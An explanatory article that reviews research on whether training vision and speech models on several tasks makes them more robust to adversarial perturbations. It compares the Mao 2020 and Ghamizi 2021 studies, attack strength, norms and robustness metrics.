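# Why multi-task training can fail to make speech and vision models robust to adversarial attack, and what has been proposed to fix it

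## What does it mean for a multi-task model to be robust, and how is that measured?

Multi-task learning means training one neural network to do several jobs from the same input, such as outlining the cars in a photograph and estimating how far away they are. An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to the input that makes the network err. *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) reported that vision networks trained on several tasks held up better under attack than networks trained on one. Others have since repeated the experiment with different attacks, and with speech, and have not always found the same gain. Part of the disagreement comes from measurement, because whether a model counts as robust depends on what the attacker wants, how hard the attacker tries and which metric is used.

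### One encoder, several heads

The multi-task models discussed here have a shared encoder, which turns an input into features, and a head for each task, which turns those features into an output. In a driving model like the one Mao and colleagues trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs, one head does semantic segmentation, labelling every pixel as road, pavement, car and so on. Another head estimates the depth at every pixel. The speech recogniser in *Hear No Evil* (Das and Chau, 2022) uses its encoder's features both to transcribe speech and to predict whether the speaker's accent is American or Indian.

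Training needs a single number to push down. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, write it in the usual way, as a weighted sum:

L = Σ wᵢLᵢ

Here Lᵢ is the loss on task i, which measures how wrong that head's output is, and wᵢ is the task weight. Suppose the driving model has a segmentation loss of 0.8 and a depth loss of 2.0. With weights of 1 and 0.1, the total is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0, and depth contributes a fifth of it. When one task matters most, researchers call it the main task and the others auxiliary tasks. Mao and colleagues gave the main task a weight of 1 and the auxiliary tasks much smaller weights, as low as 0.001 in one Cityscapes model.

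The speech loss needs an extra weighting step because the recogniser produces transcripts in two ways. A CTC head scores units of text for each short slice of audio, and an attention decoder generates the transcript one unit at a time. Das and Chau combine the losses of these two heads, then combine the result with the accent loss. If transcription gets 0.7 of the total weight and the two heads share it equally, each head's loss has a weight of 0.35 and the accent loss has a weight of 0.30.

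These weights shape the encoder during training, but an attacker has the finished model and can weight the tasks in any way that helps the attack.

### Adversarial examples and budgets

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defines an adversarial example as an input x′ that is close to a natural input x and that the model gets wrong. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong answer chosen in advance. Targeted attacks are harder to carry out, so resisting them is a weaker form of robustness. A model that withstands every untargeted attack also withstands the targeted ones, but the reverse does not hold.

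In their speech experiments, Das and Chau used targeted attacks because they considered an attacker who can choose the transcript more dangerous than one who can only make it wrong. A recogniser can resist a targeted attack and still produce a nonsensical transcript. They add that errors measured against the true transcript followed the same trend, but they give no figures.

Defining "close" requires a way of measuring distance and a limit on that distance, called the perturbation budget. The L-infinity norm of a change is the largest change to any single value, so a budget of 4/255 lets the attacker move every colour value in an image by up to 4 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The L2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A change of 0.03 to one pixel and 0.04 to another has an L-infinity norm of 0.04 and an L2 norm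 of 0.05.

The two norms give similar values for a change to two pixels, but very different values for a change to a real image. Mao and colleagues trained on Cityscapes images of 680 by 340 pixels, or 693,600 values across three colours. If an attacker moves every value by 4/255, the change has an L-infinity size of 4/255 but an L2 length of about 13. A finding under one norm therefore may not hold under the other. The vision experiments here mostly use L-infinity, while Das and Chau allowed an L2 change of 2.0 to the recording.

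*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives one common definition of robustness as the worst loss an attacker can cause within the budget, averaged over inputs. Finding the true maximum is usually intractable, so researchers run the best attack they have and report the loss it causes. The model may therefore be less robust than the reported figure suggests, but not more.

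### How projected gradient descent works

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It relies on the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to each input value, which shows which way to nudge each pixel to make the loss grow. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the L-infinity version as

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL))

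where α is the step size and Π, the projection, brings the result back within the budget.

For example, an image might have two pixels with values (0.50, 0.20), and the attack might have a budget of 0.03 and a step size of 0.02. For simplicity, the attack starts at the image itself, although in practice it usually starts at a random point nearby.

1. Say the input gradient is (0.8, −0.1). Only the signs count, so the first pixel goes up by 0.02 and the second goes down by 0.02, giving (0.52, 0.18). Both changes are within budget.
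2. At this new point the gradient is different, say (0.5, 0.3). Both pixels go up by 0.02, giving (0.54, 0.20). The first pixel is now 0.04 from where it began, so the projection cuts it back to 0.53. The result is (0.53, 0.20).

The attack repeats this many times. Under an L2 budget, each step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the total change if its length exceeds the budget. With a budget of 0.03, a change of (0.03, 0.04) has length 0.05, so it is multiplied by 0.6 to give (0.018, 0.024). In a targeted attack, the loss measures distance from the attacker's chosen answer, and the steps reduce that loss.

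The number of attack steps has a large effect on the model's score. In the 2020 tests by Mao and colleagues, a single-task segmentation model scored 48.58 out of 100 on clean images. A one-step attack lowered this to 26.35, and with the same budget, PGD lowered it to 13.04 in ten steps and 10.15 in a hundred. Even a hundred steps of PGD did not find the lowest possible score, since Houdini, an attack that targets the segmentation score more directly, reached 5.04 within the same budget.

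The speech attack was still improving at 2,000 steps. In Das and Chau's 2022 tests, the score for the model with only an attention decoder (lower means a better attack) fell from 93.35 after 500 steps to 57.57 after 1,500 and 49.79 after 2,000. One check that Carlini and colleagues recommend is to double the number of steps and confirm that the attack does no better, and these results would fail it. They show how much a model slows an attacker down. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argue in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that slowing an attack should not count as robustness, because a model is no safer if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

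### Attacking one task, several tasks, or the defence itself

A single-task attack on a multi-task model raises the loss of one task and ignores the rest. Mao and colleagues give the example of making a car misread the colour of a traffic light, which may cause an accident even if every other output is correct. A multi-task attack raises the joint loss, and suits an attacker who cannot target the tasks separately or who faces a system that combines their outputs. The speech attack is a single-task attack by this definition, because its loss includes the transcript heads but not the accent head.

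Robustness to a multi-task attack is weak evidence of robustness to a single-task one, since an attacker who ignores the other tasks can use the whole perturbation budget on the target task. The joint loss can also be misleading. Depth has no upper limit, and Mao and colleagues suspected that its wide range of values gave it unusually large gradients. If so, an attack on the unweighted sum of the losses may mostly affect depth and have little effect on segmentation.

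Adaptive attacks address problems of this kind. Athalye and colleagues define them as attacks built after the defence is complete, using full knowledge of how it works. Against a multi-task model, the attacker could rebalance the tasks at every step, as Ghamizi and colleagues did. But attacks described as adaptive can still be weak. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen published defences they examined, mostly with simpler attacks than the defences' inventors had tried. Nearly all of these defences had withstood adaptive attacks by their inventors.

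The usual culprit is gradient masking, in which a model gives the attacker useless gradients although adversarial examples still exist. Imagine a network that rounds its input to a few coarse levels before doing anything else. Its input gradient is zero almost everywhere, so PGD stands still. A change that crosses a rounding boundary still alters the answer, and an attacker can find it by other means. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They list five warning signs:

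- one-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps;
- attacks that never use the gradient do better than attacks that do;
- some inputs survive even when the budget is unlimited;
- random guessing finds adversarial examples where gradients find none;
- a larger budget brings the attacker no more success.

Any of these is a reason to distrust a result, but their absence does not prove the result sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had come to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it does not cover every case of masking.

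### Input gradients and parameter gradients

Researchers studying multi-task robustness often say that tasks' gradients "conflict", which can refer to either of two gradients. The input gradient measures how the loss changes with the image when the network is fixed, and attackers use it to increase the loss. The parameter gradient measures how the loss changes with the network's internal weights when the image is fixed, and training uses it to reduce the loss. Mądry and colleagues put both into one formula for adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples generated during training. The formula combines an inner maximisation of the loss over changes to the input with an outer minimisation over the parameters.

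When two tasks have opposed input gradients, attacking both at once can be less effective. Suppose that for a two-pixel image the segmentation loss has the input gradient (1, −2) and the depth loss has (−1, 1.5). The gradients mostly cancel, leaving a sum of (0, −0.5), so the best attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.01 raises the summed loss by only about 0.005. The claim that more tasks bring more robustness is based on this cancellation. But an attacker who cares only about segmentation can ignore depth and raise the segmentation loss by about 0.03 with the same budget.

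Opposed parameter gradients interfere with training. In a network with two parameters, the segmentation loss might have the parameter gradient (1, 2) and the depth loss (−2, 0.5). Their inner product is −2 + 1 = −1, and researchers call a negative inner product gradient conflict. A training step that lowers the segmentation loss by changing the parameters by (−0.1, −0.2) raises the depth loss by about 0.1. Opposed parameter gradients and opposed image gradients need not occur together, so two tasks whose image gradients are opposed can still train well together.

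### Reading the damage

For a classifier, one can measure robustness by counting the inputs on which an attack succeeds. A segmentation or depth map is rarely entirely right or wrong, so a success rate would need an arbitrary threshold, as Ghamizi and colleagues point out.

Segmentation is usually measured by mean intersection over union, an overlap score where higher is better. If 80 pixels are road and the model marks 70 as road, 60 of them correctly, the intersection is 60 and the union is 90, so the score for road is 0.67. The overall score is the average over all classes. For depth, Mao and colleagues report the absolute error, the average gap between the predicted and true values, where lower is better. Neither measure can be used to compare one task with another.

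Ghamizi and colleagues introduced relative task vulnerability to measure robustness. It is the rise in error under attack divided by the clean error, calculated for each image and then averaged. A lower score is meant to indicate a more robust model, but dividing by the clean error can make a model look more robust because it is less accurate on clean images. For example, a model whose error rises from 0.10 to 0.60 under attack scores 5, while one whose error rises from 0.20 to 0.60 scores 2. The second model looks more than twice as robust, even though it has the same error under attack and a higher clean error.

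This happens with real models too. The table below uses depth errors that Mao and colleagues published in 2020 for models trained on Taskonomy, a set of indoor photographs. The last column is calculated from their averages, so it only approximates a measure that computes the ratio for each image.

| Auxiliary task added to depth | Clean error (×10⁻²) | Error under attack (×10⁻²) | Relative rise |
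|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.852 | 11.491 | 3.03 |
| Surface curvature | 4.690 | 5.035 | 0.07 |
| Segmentation | 2.734 | 4.712 | 0.72 |

By the relative measure, curvature is ten times better than segmentation as a partner task, but segmentation gives lower error both with and without an attack. Curvature scores better only because training with it raised the error without an attack so much.

The measure is also unreliable for comparing tasks, which was its purpose. If the error is one minus the overlap score, it cannot exceed 1, so a model with a clean error of 0.5 can never score above 1 on this measure. An error with no upper limit can grow to many times its clean value. In the 2021 tests, equally weighted two-task models under single-task PGD attacks scored between 0.86 and 0.97 on segmentation and between 12.93 and 19.29 on finding the edges where one object hides another. Some of that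 gap may reflect a real difference in robustness, but the measure cannot show how much. Reporting the clean error and the attacked error side by side is safer.

Robustness in speech models has its own measure, the adversarially targeted word error rate (AdvTWER). An ordinary word error rate counts the words one must substitute, delete or insert to turn the output into the correct transcript, then divides by the length of that transcript. AdvTWER uses the attacker's chosen sentence in place of the correct transcript, so zero means the output matches that sentence exactly and a high score means the attack fell short. Extra words in the output can push the score past 100, and one of Das and Chau's models reached 101.04. Their target sentences were mock Latin, chosen to share few words with the real ones, so a perfect transcript and gibberish would both score around 100.

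### Comparing with a single-task model

A robustness gain can be credited to the extra task only if the models trained with and without it are otherwise comparable. They should have the same encoder and main head, since Mądry and colleagues found in 2017 that larger networks withstand strong attacks better. They should also learn from the same data and take inputs of the same size. Mao and colleagues kept image dimensions equal because the number of input values affects robustness. The attack should use the same norm and budget on both models, with enough steps to level off on each. If either model calls for an adaptive attack, putting equal effort into attacking both matters more than using identical settings.

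Tuning can bias even a comparison that meets all of these conditions. For each pair of tasks in their 2020 Taskonomy experiments, Mao and colleagues tried auxiliary weights of 0.1 and 0.01 and kept whichever gave the more robust model. A single-task model has no such weight to choose, so it got one attempt while the multi-task model got two. The speech baselines have a different problem. Das and Chau fine-tuned a public recogniser that had already been trained with both transcript heads. If their single-task baselines also started from that recogniser, as the description suggests, their encoder had already learned from both heads, and only the last stage of training was single-task.

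## Why was training on more tasks expected to make a model harder to attack?

An attack on several tasks at once is weaker when the tasks' input gradients partly cancel, and adding tasks creates more chances for this. In 2020 Mao and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem about attacks on all of a model's tasks. They also claimed that an extra task helps protect the main task when only the main task is attacked. The theorem does not cover this claim, which rests on their experiments.

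### The input gradient as a measure of vulnerability

The proof starts from a result about ordinary classifiers. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, worked out how far an attacker can raise the loss with a very small change to the input. Over a short enough distance the loss behaves like a straight slope, so its rise is the inner product of the change and the input gradient. The attacker picks the change that makes this product as large as the budget allows, which gives

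ΔL ≈ ε · ‖∇ₓL‖

where ε is the perturbation budget and ‖∇ₓL‖ is the size of the input gradient. How to measure that size depends on the attacker's norm. Under an L2 budget it is the gradient's ordinary length. Under an L-infinity budget, where every pixel can move by the full ε, it is the sum of the absolute values, known as the L1 norm. For a gradient of (3, −4) and a budget of 0.01, the loss rises by 0.05 in the L2 case and by 0.07 in the L-infinity case.

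This first-order approximation is exact only for vanishingly small changes. For larger ones, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out, the curvature of the loss could matter more than its slope. They tested this on small networks that sort CIFAR-10's tiny photographs into ten classes, using PGD with a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range. Networks with larger average gradients were more vulnerable, and the relationship was almost the same for every training method. Mao and colleagues mostly used a budget of 4/255, which is about three times as large.

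Newer evidence suggests that gradient size matters at 4/255 too. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) trained an image classifier, a transformer with smooth activation functions, with a penalty on the size of its input gradient and no adversarial examples. Under a standard set of attacks it kept 51.58% accuracy, compared with 56.12% for adversarial training and zero for ordinary training. The penalty failed on a residual network with ReLU, an activation function with a sharp corner, but worked once they replaced ReLU with a smooth alternative. The residual networks in the multi-task experiments normally use ReLU, so the evidence that shrinking their gradients makes them robust is weaker. Gradient size may still be a fair measure of their robustness, because the failure was in training with the penalty.

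### Averaging the gradients of several tasks

Mao and colleagues apply the same approximation to a model with M tasks. They give every task a weight of 1/M, so the joint loss is the average of the task losses. If rᵢ is the input gradient of task i, the joint gradient is the average

R = (1/M) Σ rᵢ

and the size of R determines how far an attacker can raise the average loss. The rest of the proof works out how large R is likely to be.

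1. Squaring the length of R gives ‖R‖² = (1/M²)(Σ‖rᵢ‖² + 2Σ rᵢ·rⱼ), where the second sum runs over every pair of tasks. Opposed gradients have negative inner products, which make R shorter.
2. Next come two assumptions: that the tasks' gradients all follow the same distribution, and that they average to zero. Every task then has the same mean squared length, and the mean inner product of two gradients is their covariance. Dividing it by the mean squared length gives their correlation, ρᵢⱼ.
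3. Taking the square root gives the theorem. Vulnerability is proportional to √((1 + (2/M) Σ ρᵢⱼ)/M).

If every pair of tasks has the same correlation ρ, the formula simplifies to √((1 + (M − 1)ρ)/M). For four tasks with uncorrelated gradients, this factor is √(1/4) = 0.50, so the attacker can raise the average loss only half as far as with one task. The factor rises to √(2.5/4), or about 0.79, at a correlation of 0.5, and to 1 at a correlation of 1, where the tasks are effectively the same.

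For M independent tasks the factor is 1/√M, which Mao and colleagues state as a corollary. They add that no adversarial example could fool infinitely many uncorrelated tasks at once. The factor falls much less when tasks are correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, sixteen tasks reduce it only to 0.73, and no number of tasks reduces it below 0.71. Mao and colleagues accept that most vision tasks are correlated and treat independence as an idealised case.

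Even in the ideal case, a handful of extra tasks would probably bring a modest gain at best, far less than adversarial training achieves. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured an average input gradient size of 3,892 for a standard transformer and 37 for an adversarially trained one. Shrinking a gradient a hundredfold by averaging alone would take 10,000 independent tasks. The comparison is rough because their figures are L1 norms for a classifier.

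### What the theorem does not cover

The M in the formula is the number of tasks under attack in one trained model, so the theorem compares attacking one output with attacking several outputs of the same network. It does not compare networks trained on different numbers of tasks, because training on an extra task could lengthen or shorten each rᵢ, and the proof takes those lengths as given.

The result also depends on averaging the losses. Suppose four tasks have input gradients of length 1 at right angles to one another, and the attacker has an L2 budget of 0.01. An attack on the first task alone raises its loss by 0.01 without changing the others. An attack on all four has to split the budget and raises each loss by 0.005. The average rise is therefore half of what it would be with one task, but the total rise is 0.02, which is twice as much. With M such tasks, the gradient of the summed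 loss grows as √M, while the gradient of the average loss shrinks as 1/√M. The network and the attack are the same in both calculations. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues similarly warn that rescaling a classifier's weights changes how far an attack raises the loss without changing the classifier's decisions.

In this example, the model is protected against an attacker who wants to harm all four tasks, because the attack does half as much damage to each. But the theorem doesn't limit the damage from an attack on the first task alone, which depends only on the length of r₁.

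The assumptions are also open to question. Mao and colleagues say the gradients average to zero because the model has converged. Convergence brings the average parameter gradient close to zero, but the theorem requires the average input gradient to be zero. If the tasks' input gradients share a component, adding tasks will not cancel it. If that component made up a quarter of the mean squared length, four otherwise independent tasks would give a factor of 0.66 instead of 0.50, and no number of tasks would bring it below 0.50.

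Adding an independent second task lowers joint vulnerability only if its gradient is less than √3, or about 1.73, times as long as the first task's. For example, if the first gradient has length 1 and the second has length 3, the averaged gradient has length √(1 + 9)/2, or about 1.58, so the joint loss is easier to raise than the first task's loss alone. Ghamizi and colleagues suspected in 2021 that the theorem's assumptions were too restrictive to hold in practice, and tested its prediction on a larger scale.

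A smaller gap is that the proof uses the L2 norm, while the experiments use L-infinity attacks. The result may carry over to L-infinity attacks, because the measures of gradient size that correspond to the two norms rose almost in proportion to each other in the CIFAR-10 networks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues. However, those networks were single-task classifiers.

### Treating every pixel as a task

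A segmentation model makes a separate decision for each pixel, so it can be treated as a model with thousands of tasks. Mao and colleagues used this to test the theorem directly. They attacked randomly chosen pixels in a trained Cityscapes model and averaged the results over 20 random draws. As they attacked more pixels at once, the joint gradient shrank and accuracy under attack rose. Accuracy rose fastest at first, when the chosen pixels were few and far apart, and more slowly as the selection came to include neighbouring pixels with similar gradients. This experiment fits the theorem better than the others because the model stayed fixed while the number of targets changed.

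They also argued that the theorem explains why earlier researchers had found segmentation models inherently more robust than classifiers. Later work casts doubt on that robustness. The usual attack on a segmentation model adds up the cross-entropy loss, a measure of how little probability the model gives the right class, over all pixels. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) shows that the pixels with the largest gradients under this loss are the ones the model already gets badly wrong. As a result, pixels that PGD has already flipped strongly influence its later steps.

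Croce and colleagues fixed this with losses that ignore the flipped pixels or give them less weight, and combined several such attacks. With a budget of 1/255, their attacks cut an ordinary segmentation model's pixel accuracy from 93.4% to 4.9%. CosPGD, an earlier attack built for segmentation, had left it at 17.2%. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) also reports that most of the leading robust segmentation models are far more sensitive than earlier tests had indicated, and that small objects are often easy to attack even when large ones are not. Having many outputs makes the attacker's search harder, as Mao and colleagues expected. But much of the apparent robustness came from attacks that searched badly, and Mao and colleagues' PGD scores for segmentation are probably too high for the same reason.

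### Attacks on all tasks at once

On Cityscapes, Mao and colleagues trained one model on segmentation alone, one on segmentation and depth, and one on both plus an autoencoder task (reproducing the input image). Under a multi-task PGD attack, the segmentation score rose from 15.75 for the single-task model to 16.01 with depth and 16.36 with both extra tasks. The depth error fell more clearly, from 6.81 for a model trained on depth alone to 6.08 with segmentation and 5.81 with all three tasks.

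This comparison favours the multi-task models because the attacker has to split the budget only when attacking them. Given that advantage, a gain of 0.6 points in segmentation is small.

On the Taskonomy dataset, the researchers started with segmentation and added depth, edges, keypoints (distinctive points in the image), surface normals (the direction each surface faces) and reshading (how the scene would look under a particular light). The joint gradient generally shrank as they added tasks. The exception was depth, whose unusually large gradient violates the assumption that all the tasks' gradients are the same size. Scores under multi-task attack were generally better than those of the single-task models, by up to 7 points in segmentation.

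### Attacks on the main task alone

The more surprising claim is about an attacker who ignores the auxiliary tasks. The table gives the 2020 segmentation scores on Cityscapes under such an attack, with a budget of 4/255. None of the models were trained on adversarial examples.

| Auxiliary task added to segmentation | Clean score | Score under 100-step PGD | Score under Houdini |
|---|---|---|---|
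| None | 48.58 | 10.15 | 5.04 |
| Depth | 48.61 | 10.51 | 5.14 |
| Autoencoder | 49.61 | 11.22 | 6.24 |
| Depth and autoencoder | 48.19 | 11.52 | 6.21 |

Adding the autoencoder raised the attacked score by 1.07 points and the clean score by 1.03. PGD lowered both models' scores by about 38.4 points, so most of this gain could reflect a better segmentation model. The model with both auxiliary tasks is stronger evidence, since its clean score was slightly lower than the single-task model's but its attacked score was 1.37 points higher. With depth as the main task, the error under 100-step PGD fell from 10.8 to 9.69 when segmentation was added and to 9.74 when the autoencoder was added. With both, the error was 10.41, so adding the second task removed most of the benefit of the first.

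The auxiliary weights make these results harder to interpret. All three multi-task segmentation models used a weight of 0.001. The depth models used 0.1 with one auxiliary task and 0.01 with two, so the number of tasks and their weights changed together. A weight of 0.001 is also far from the equal weights in the theorem. If two independent gradients are equally long, averaging them with equal weights gives a joint gradient 0.71 times as long as either one. With weights of 1 and 0.001, the factor is 0.999, so the gradients barely cancel.

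Any benefit must therefore come from how the auxiliary task changes the encoder during training. Researchers often explain multi-task learning's gains on unattacked inputs by saying that a second task helps the encoder learn more useful features. That may explain robustness too, but a task with a weight of 0.001 can have very little influence on the encoder unless its loss is large. The published scores also come from only one model per combination, so it is hard to tell how much of a one-point difference would remain if the models were retrained.

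Mao and colleagues ran a much broader test on Taskonomy. They paired each of 11 main tasks with each of the other ten, which gave 110 models, and attacked the main task of each model with 50-step PGD. They report that 90 of the 110 were more robust than the matching single-task model, with an average relative improvement of 10.23%. However, their table of relative changes shows 88 gains and 22 losses, though two of the losses are smaller than 0.2%. On clean images, 70 of the models improved.

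A few large gains pull the average up, and the median improvement is about 7.6%. The largest gain was for depth trained with segmentation, where the error under attack fell by 59%. Segmentation gained from all ten partner tasks, and its score under attack rose from 13.36 to 19.32 when the partner was depth. But adding reshading to Euclidean depth (the straight-line distance from the camera) raised the error under attack by 17%.

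In the full scores in Mao and colleagues' supplement, the single-task model for Euclidean depth has an error of 0.00637 on clean images and 0.00485 under attack. The error is also lower under attack with every partner task. A successful attack cannot reduce the error, so either the attack failed or one set of figures has the wrong units. If only the units are wrong, the relative gains still hold. Excluding Euclidean depth, the average improvement over the remaining 100 models is 9.0%.

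The autoencoder was the only main task that became less robust on average when trained with a second task. Its robustness fell by a mean of 0.87%, and it fell with seven of its ten partners. As an auxiliary task, however, it improved the robustness of other main tasks by an average of 18%, second only to segmentation at 20%. The average improvement from reshading was 3.5%. All of these models were trained on two tasks, so the number of tasks cannot explain the differences between them.

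The length of training may account for some of the gains. Mao and colleagues trained their Taskonomy models for 150 epochs, or passes through the data, and the Cityscapes models in the table for 200. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that training a classifier after its training loss stops falling can improve its accuracy but severely damages its robustness. If an auxiliary task slows progress on the main task, a multi-task model will be at an earlier stage of training than a single-task model after the same number of epochs, and may look more robust for that reason alone. Attacking both models at several points during training would show whether this happened.

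## When does adding a task make a model easier to attack?

In 2021 Ghamizi and colleagues repeated the Taskonomy experiment on a larger scale and found that adding tasks often failed to protect a model and sometimes made it more vulnerable. They trained 935 models, each on a main task and one or more auxiliary tasks, with all tasks weighted equally. Their standard encoder was ResNet-18, a fairly small residual network that Mao and colleagues had also used on Taskonomy. They usually attacked the models using PGD with 25 steps and an L-infinity budget of 8/255, twice the budget of the 2020 single-task attacks.

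Ghamizi and colleagues did not retest Cityscapes, which they considered a poor benchmark because its images vary less and models trained on such data are weak even against single-task attacks. Their study therefore neither confirms nor refutes the small gains that Mao and colleagues reported on street photographs.

### Norm, budget and encoder size

The 2021 results agreed with the 2020 study under L2 attacks, but under L-infinity attacks extra tasks did not reliably help, whether the attacker targeted one task or all of them. The choice of norm cannot explain the disagreement, because the 2020 study also used L-infinity attacks.

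Changing the norm also changes the strength of the attack. Ghamizi and colleagues give a budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, for both norms. On a 256 by 256 colour image, an L-infinity attack with that budget can change the image by an L2 distance of about 13.9, more than 400 times what the L2 attack allows. The extra tasks may have helped under L2 simply because the attack was so weak.

Their results at different budgets fit this explanation. They tested L-infinity budgets of 4/255, 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255 and found the benefit unreliable above 4/255. Mao and colleagues ran their single-task attacks at 4/255, so the studies do not contradict each other on this point.

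Encoder size made a larger difference. Ghamizi and colleagues trained pairs of tasks on several encoders. With the larger residual networks, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, 80% of the multi-task models were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts when the attacker targeted one task. The 2020 study ran its single-task attacks only on small encoders, so it has no comparable test.

### Which pairs gained and which lost

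The table gives relative task vulnerability, which is the proportional rise in error, for the ResNet-18 models under single-task PGD attacks. Lower is better, and only values in the same row are comparable.

| Task attacked | Trained alone | With segmentation | With depth | With Euclidean depth | With surface normals | With occlusion edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 0.82 | – | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
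| Depth | 5.61 | 5.74 | – | 5.28 | 6.88 | 6.41 |
| Euclidean depth | 6.40 | 5.93 | 6.14 | – | 7.12 | 8.31 |
| Surface normals | 10.82 | 7.43 | 9.48 | 8.93 | – | 9.08 |
| Occlusion edges | 22.57 | 12.93 | 19.29 | 18.44 | 15.16 | – |

Nine of the 20 multi-task results are worse than the single-task result, and 11 are better. In Ghamizi and colleagues' table, surface normals and occlusion edges became less vulnerable whichever task they were paired with. This contradicts their statement that no single-task model was more vulnerable than its multi-task counterparts under L-infinity attacks.

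The 20 comparisons are not independent, because those in each row all use the same single-task model. If the edge model trained alone happened to be unusually weak, all four of its partners would look helpful.

The result for edges changed when Ghamizi and colleagues ran Auto-PGD, a stronger version of PGD that adjusts its step size as it runs. Under this attack, 11 of the 20 pairs of equally weighted tasks were more vulnerable than the single-task model. The vulnerability of edges trained alone rose less than fourfold, from 22.57 to 81.77. With a partner task it rose about nine- or tenfold, to between 135.4 and 171.8, so every partner that had seemed to protect edges now appeared to harm them. Training with a second task had apparently made PGD less effective without making the model more robust, as gradient masking would.

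Surface normals still gained from all four partner tasks under Auto-PGD. But Mao and colleagues attacked their 110 Taskonomy pairs only with PGD. Although they found that using more than 50 steps made little difference, the edge models show that a better attack can find weaknesses PGD misses. Some of the gains they reported in 2020 might therefore disappear under Auto-PGD too.

### How far the two studies disagree

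Besides the budget, the studies differ in how much influence the auxiliary task had. Mao and colleagues used small auxiliary-task weights, which they tuned for robustness. With equal weights, an auxiliary task can change the encoder much more, which can help or hurt robustness, and there is no tuning to screen out the cases where it hurts.

The studies also define robustness differently. Mao and colleagues compared scores under attack, while Ghamizi and colleagues compared relative increases in error. For segmentation, this choice can reverse the result. In Mao and colleagues' 2020 figures, adding surface normals raised the segmentation score from 43.19 to 46.35 on clean images and from 13.36 to 16.63 under attack. If error is one minus the score, the error under attack fell from 0.866 to 0.834. But the clean error fell by a larger proportion, so the relative increase in error rose from 0.53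 to 0.55, and the model trained with surface normals appears more vulnerable despite scoring higher under attack.

All ten partner tasks tested in 2020 improved segmentation under attack, but by an estimate from the average scores, nine of them made it worse on the relative measure.

The same effect could explain the whole segmentation row in the 2021 table. If an attack leaves almost no overlap between the predicted and true regions, the error under attack is close to 1, and the relative measure is roughly 1/(clean error) − 1. Lowering the clean error from 0.55 to 0.51 then raises the measure from 0.82 to 0.96. An auxiliary task that improved clean segmentation by this much would look harmful even if the attack destroyed both models' outputs equally. The main tables from Ghamizi and colleagues contain only the relative measure, so readers cannot use them to rule this out.

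The two studies' results are closer when the same measure is applied to both. The studies share five tasks, which make 20 combinations of a main task and a partner. Excluding those with Euclidean depth as the main task, because its 2020 scores are inconsistent, leaves 16. By scores under attack, four of these 16 did worse than the single-task model in the 2020 study. By the relative measure, six did worse in 2020 and seven in 2021, including four that did worse in both.

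The measured results for small encoders are therefore fairly compatible. The 2020 study found that a tuned auxiliary task usually helps against PGD at 4/255. The 2021 study found this benefit unreliable with equal weights, larger budgets or stronger attacks. But the replication undermines the broader claim that training on more tasks makes models robust in general. The ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 results are the hardest to reconcile with that claim.

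### Marginal vulnerability

Ghamizi and colleagues propose that the number of tasks matters less than how vulnerable each one is. They define marginal vulnerability as the change in a model's vulnerability when an attacker who already targets N of its tasks targets one more. For equally weighted tasks, they derive the bound

marginal vulnerability ≤ ε · (‖r_new‖ + max ‖rᵢ‖)

where ε is the perturbation budget, ‖r_new‖ is the average size of the new task's input gradient, and max ‖rᵢ‖ is the largest such average among the tasks already under attack. N does not appear in the bound. They conclude that the increase in vulnerability depends on how robust the new task is and how weak the weakest existing task is, regardless of how many tasks there are.

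The bound does not support such a strong conclusion. Gradient sizes are never negative, so the right-hand side is positive for any tasks with nonzero gradients. The bound only limits how much vulnerability can rise, and it would still hold if a new task made the joint attack weaker.

A tighter bound follows from the averaging argument behind the original theorem. Suppose the N tasks under attack have an average gradient R, and the attacker adds a task with gradient r.

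1. The new average gradient is (N·R + r)/(N + 1).
2. The size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes, so the new average has a size of at most (N‖R‖ + ‖r‖)/(N + 1).
3. Subtracting the old size, ‖R‖, leaves an increase of at most (‖r‖ − ‖R‖)/(N + 1).

For example, four gradients of length 2 at right angles to one another have an average of length 1. If the new gradient has length 3, the published bound allows vulnerability to rise by 5ε, while the tighter bound allows a rise of only 0.4ε. If the new gradient has length 0.5, the published bound allows vulnerability to rise by 2.5ε, but under the tighter one it must fall by at least 0.1ε.

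This supports part of the proposal. A new task can make the average loss more vulnerable only if its gradient is larger than the existing average gradient, so a fragile task can do harm. The number of tasks also matters, because each new task has less influence on the average when there are already many.

The evidence that vulnerability rises comes from an experiment by Ghamizi and colleagues. They trained a model on five tasks, then attacked one task, two tasks and so on up to five, measuring how much the joint loss rose each time. They show results for four orders of adding tasks to the attack. In two of them, most of the increase came when segmentation was added. In the other two, vulnerability rose and fell as more tasks were attacked. Across all four, segmentation contributed most to the increase.

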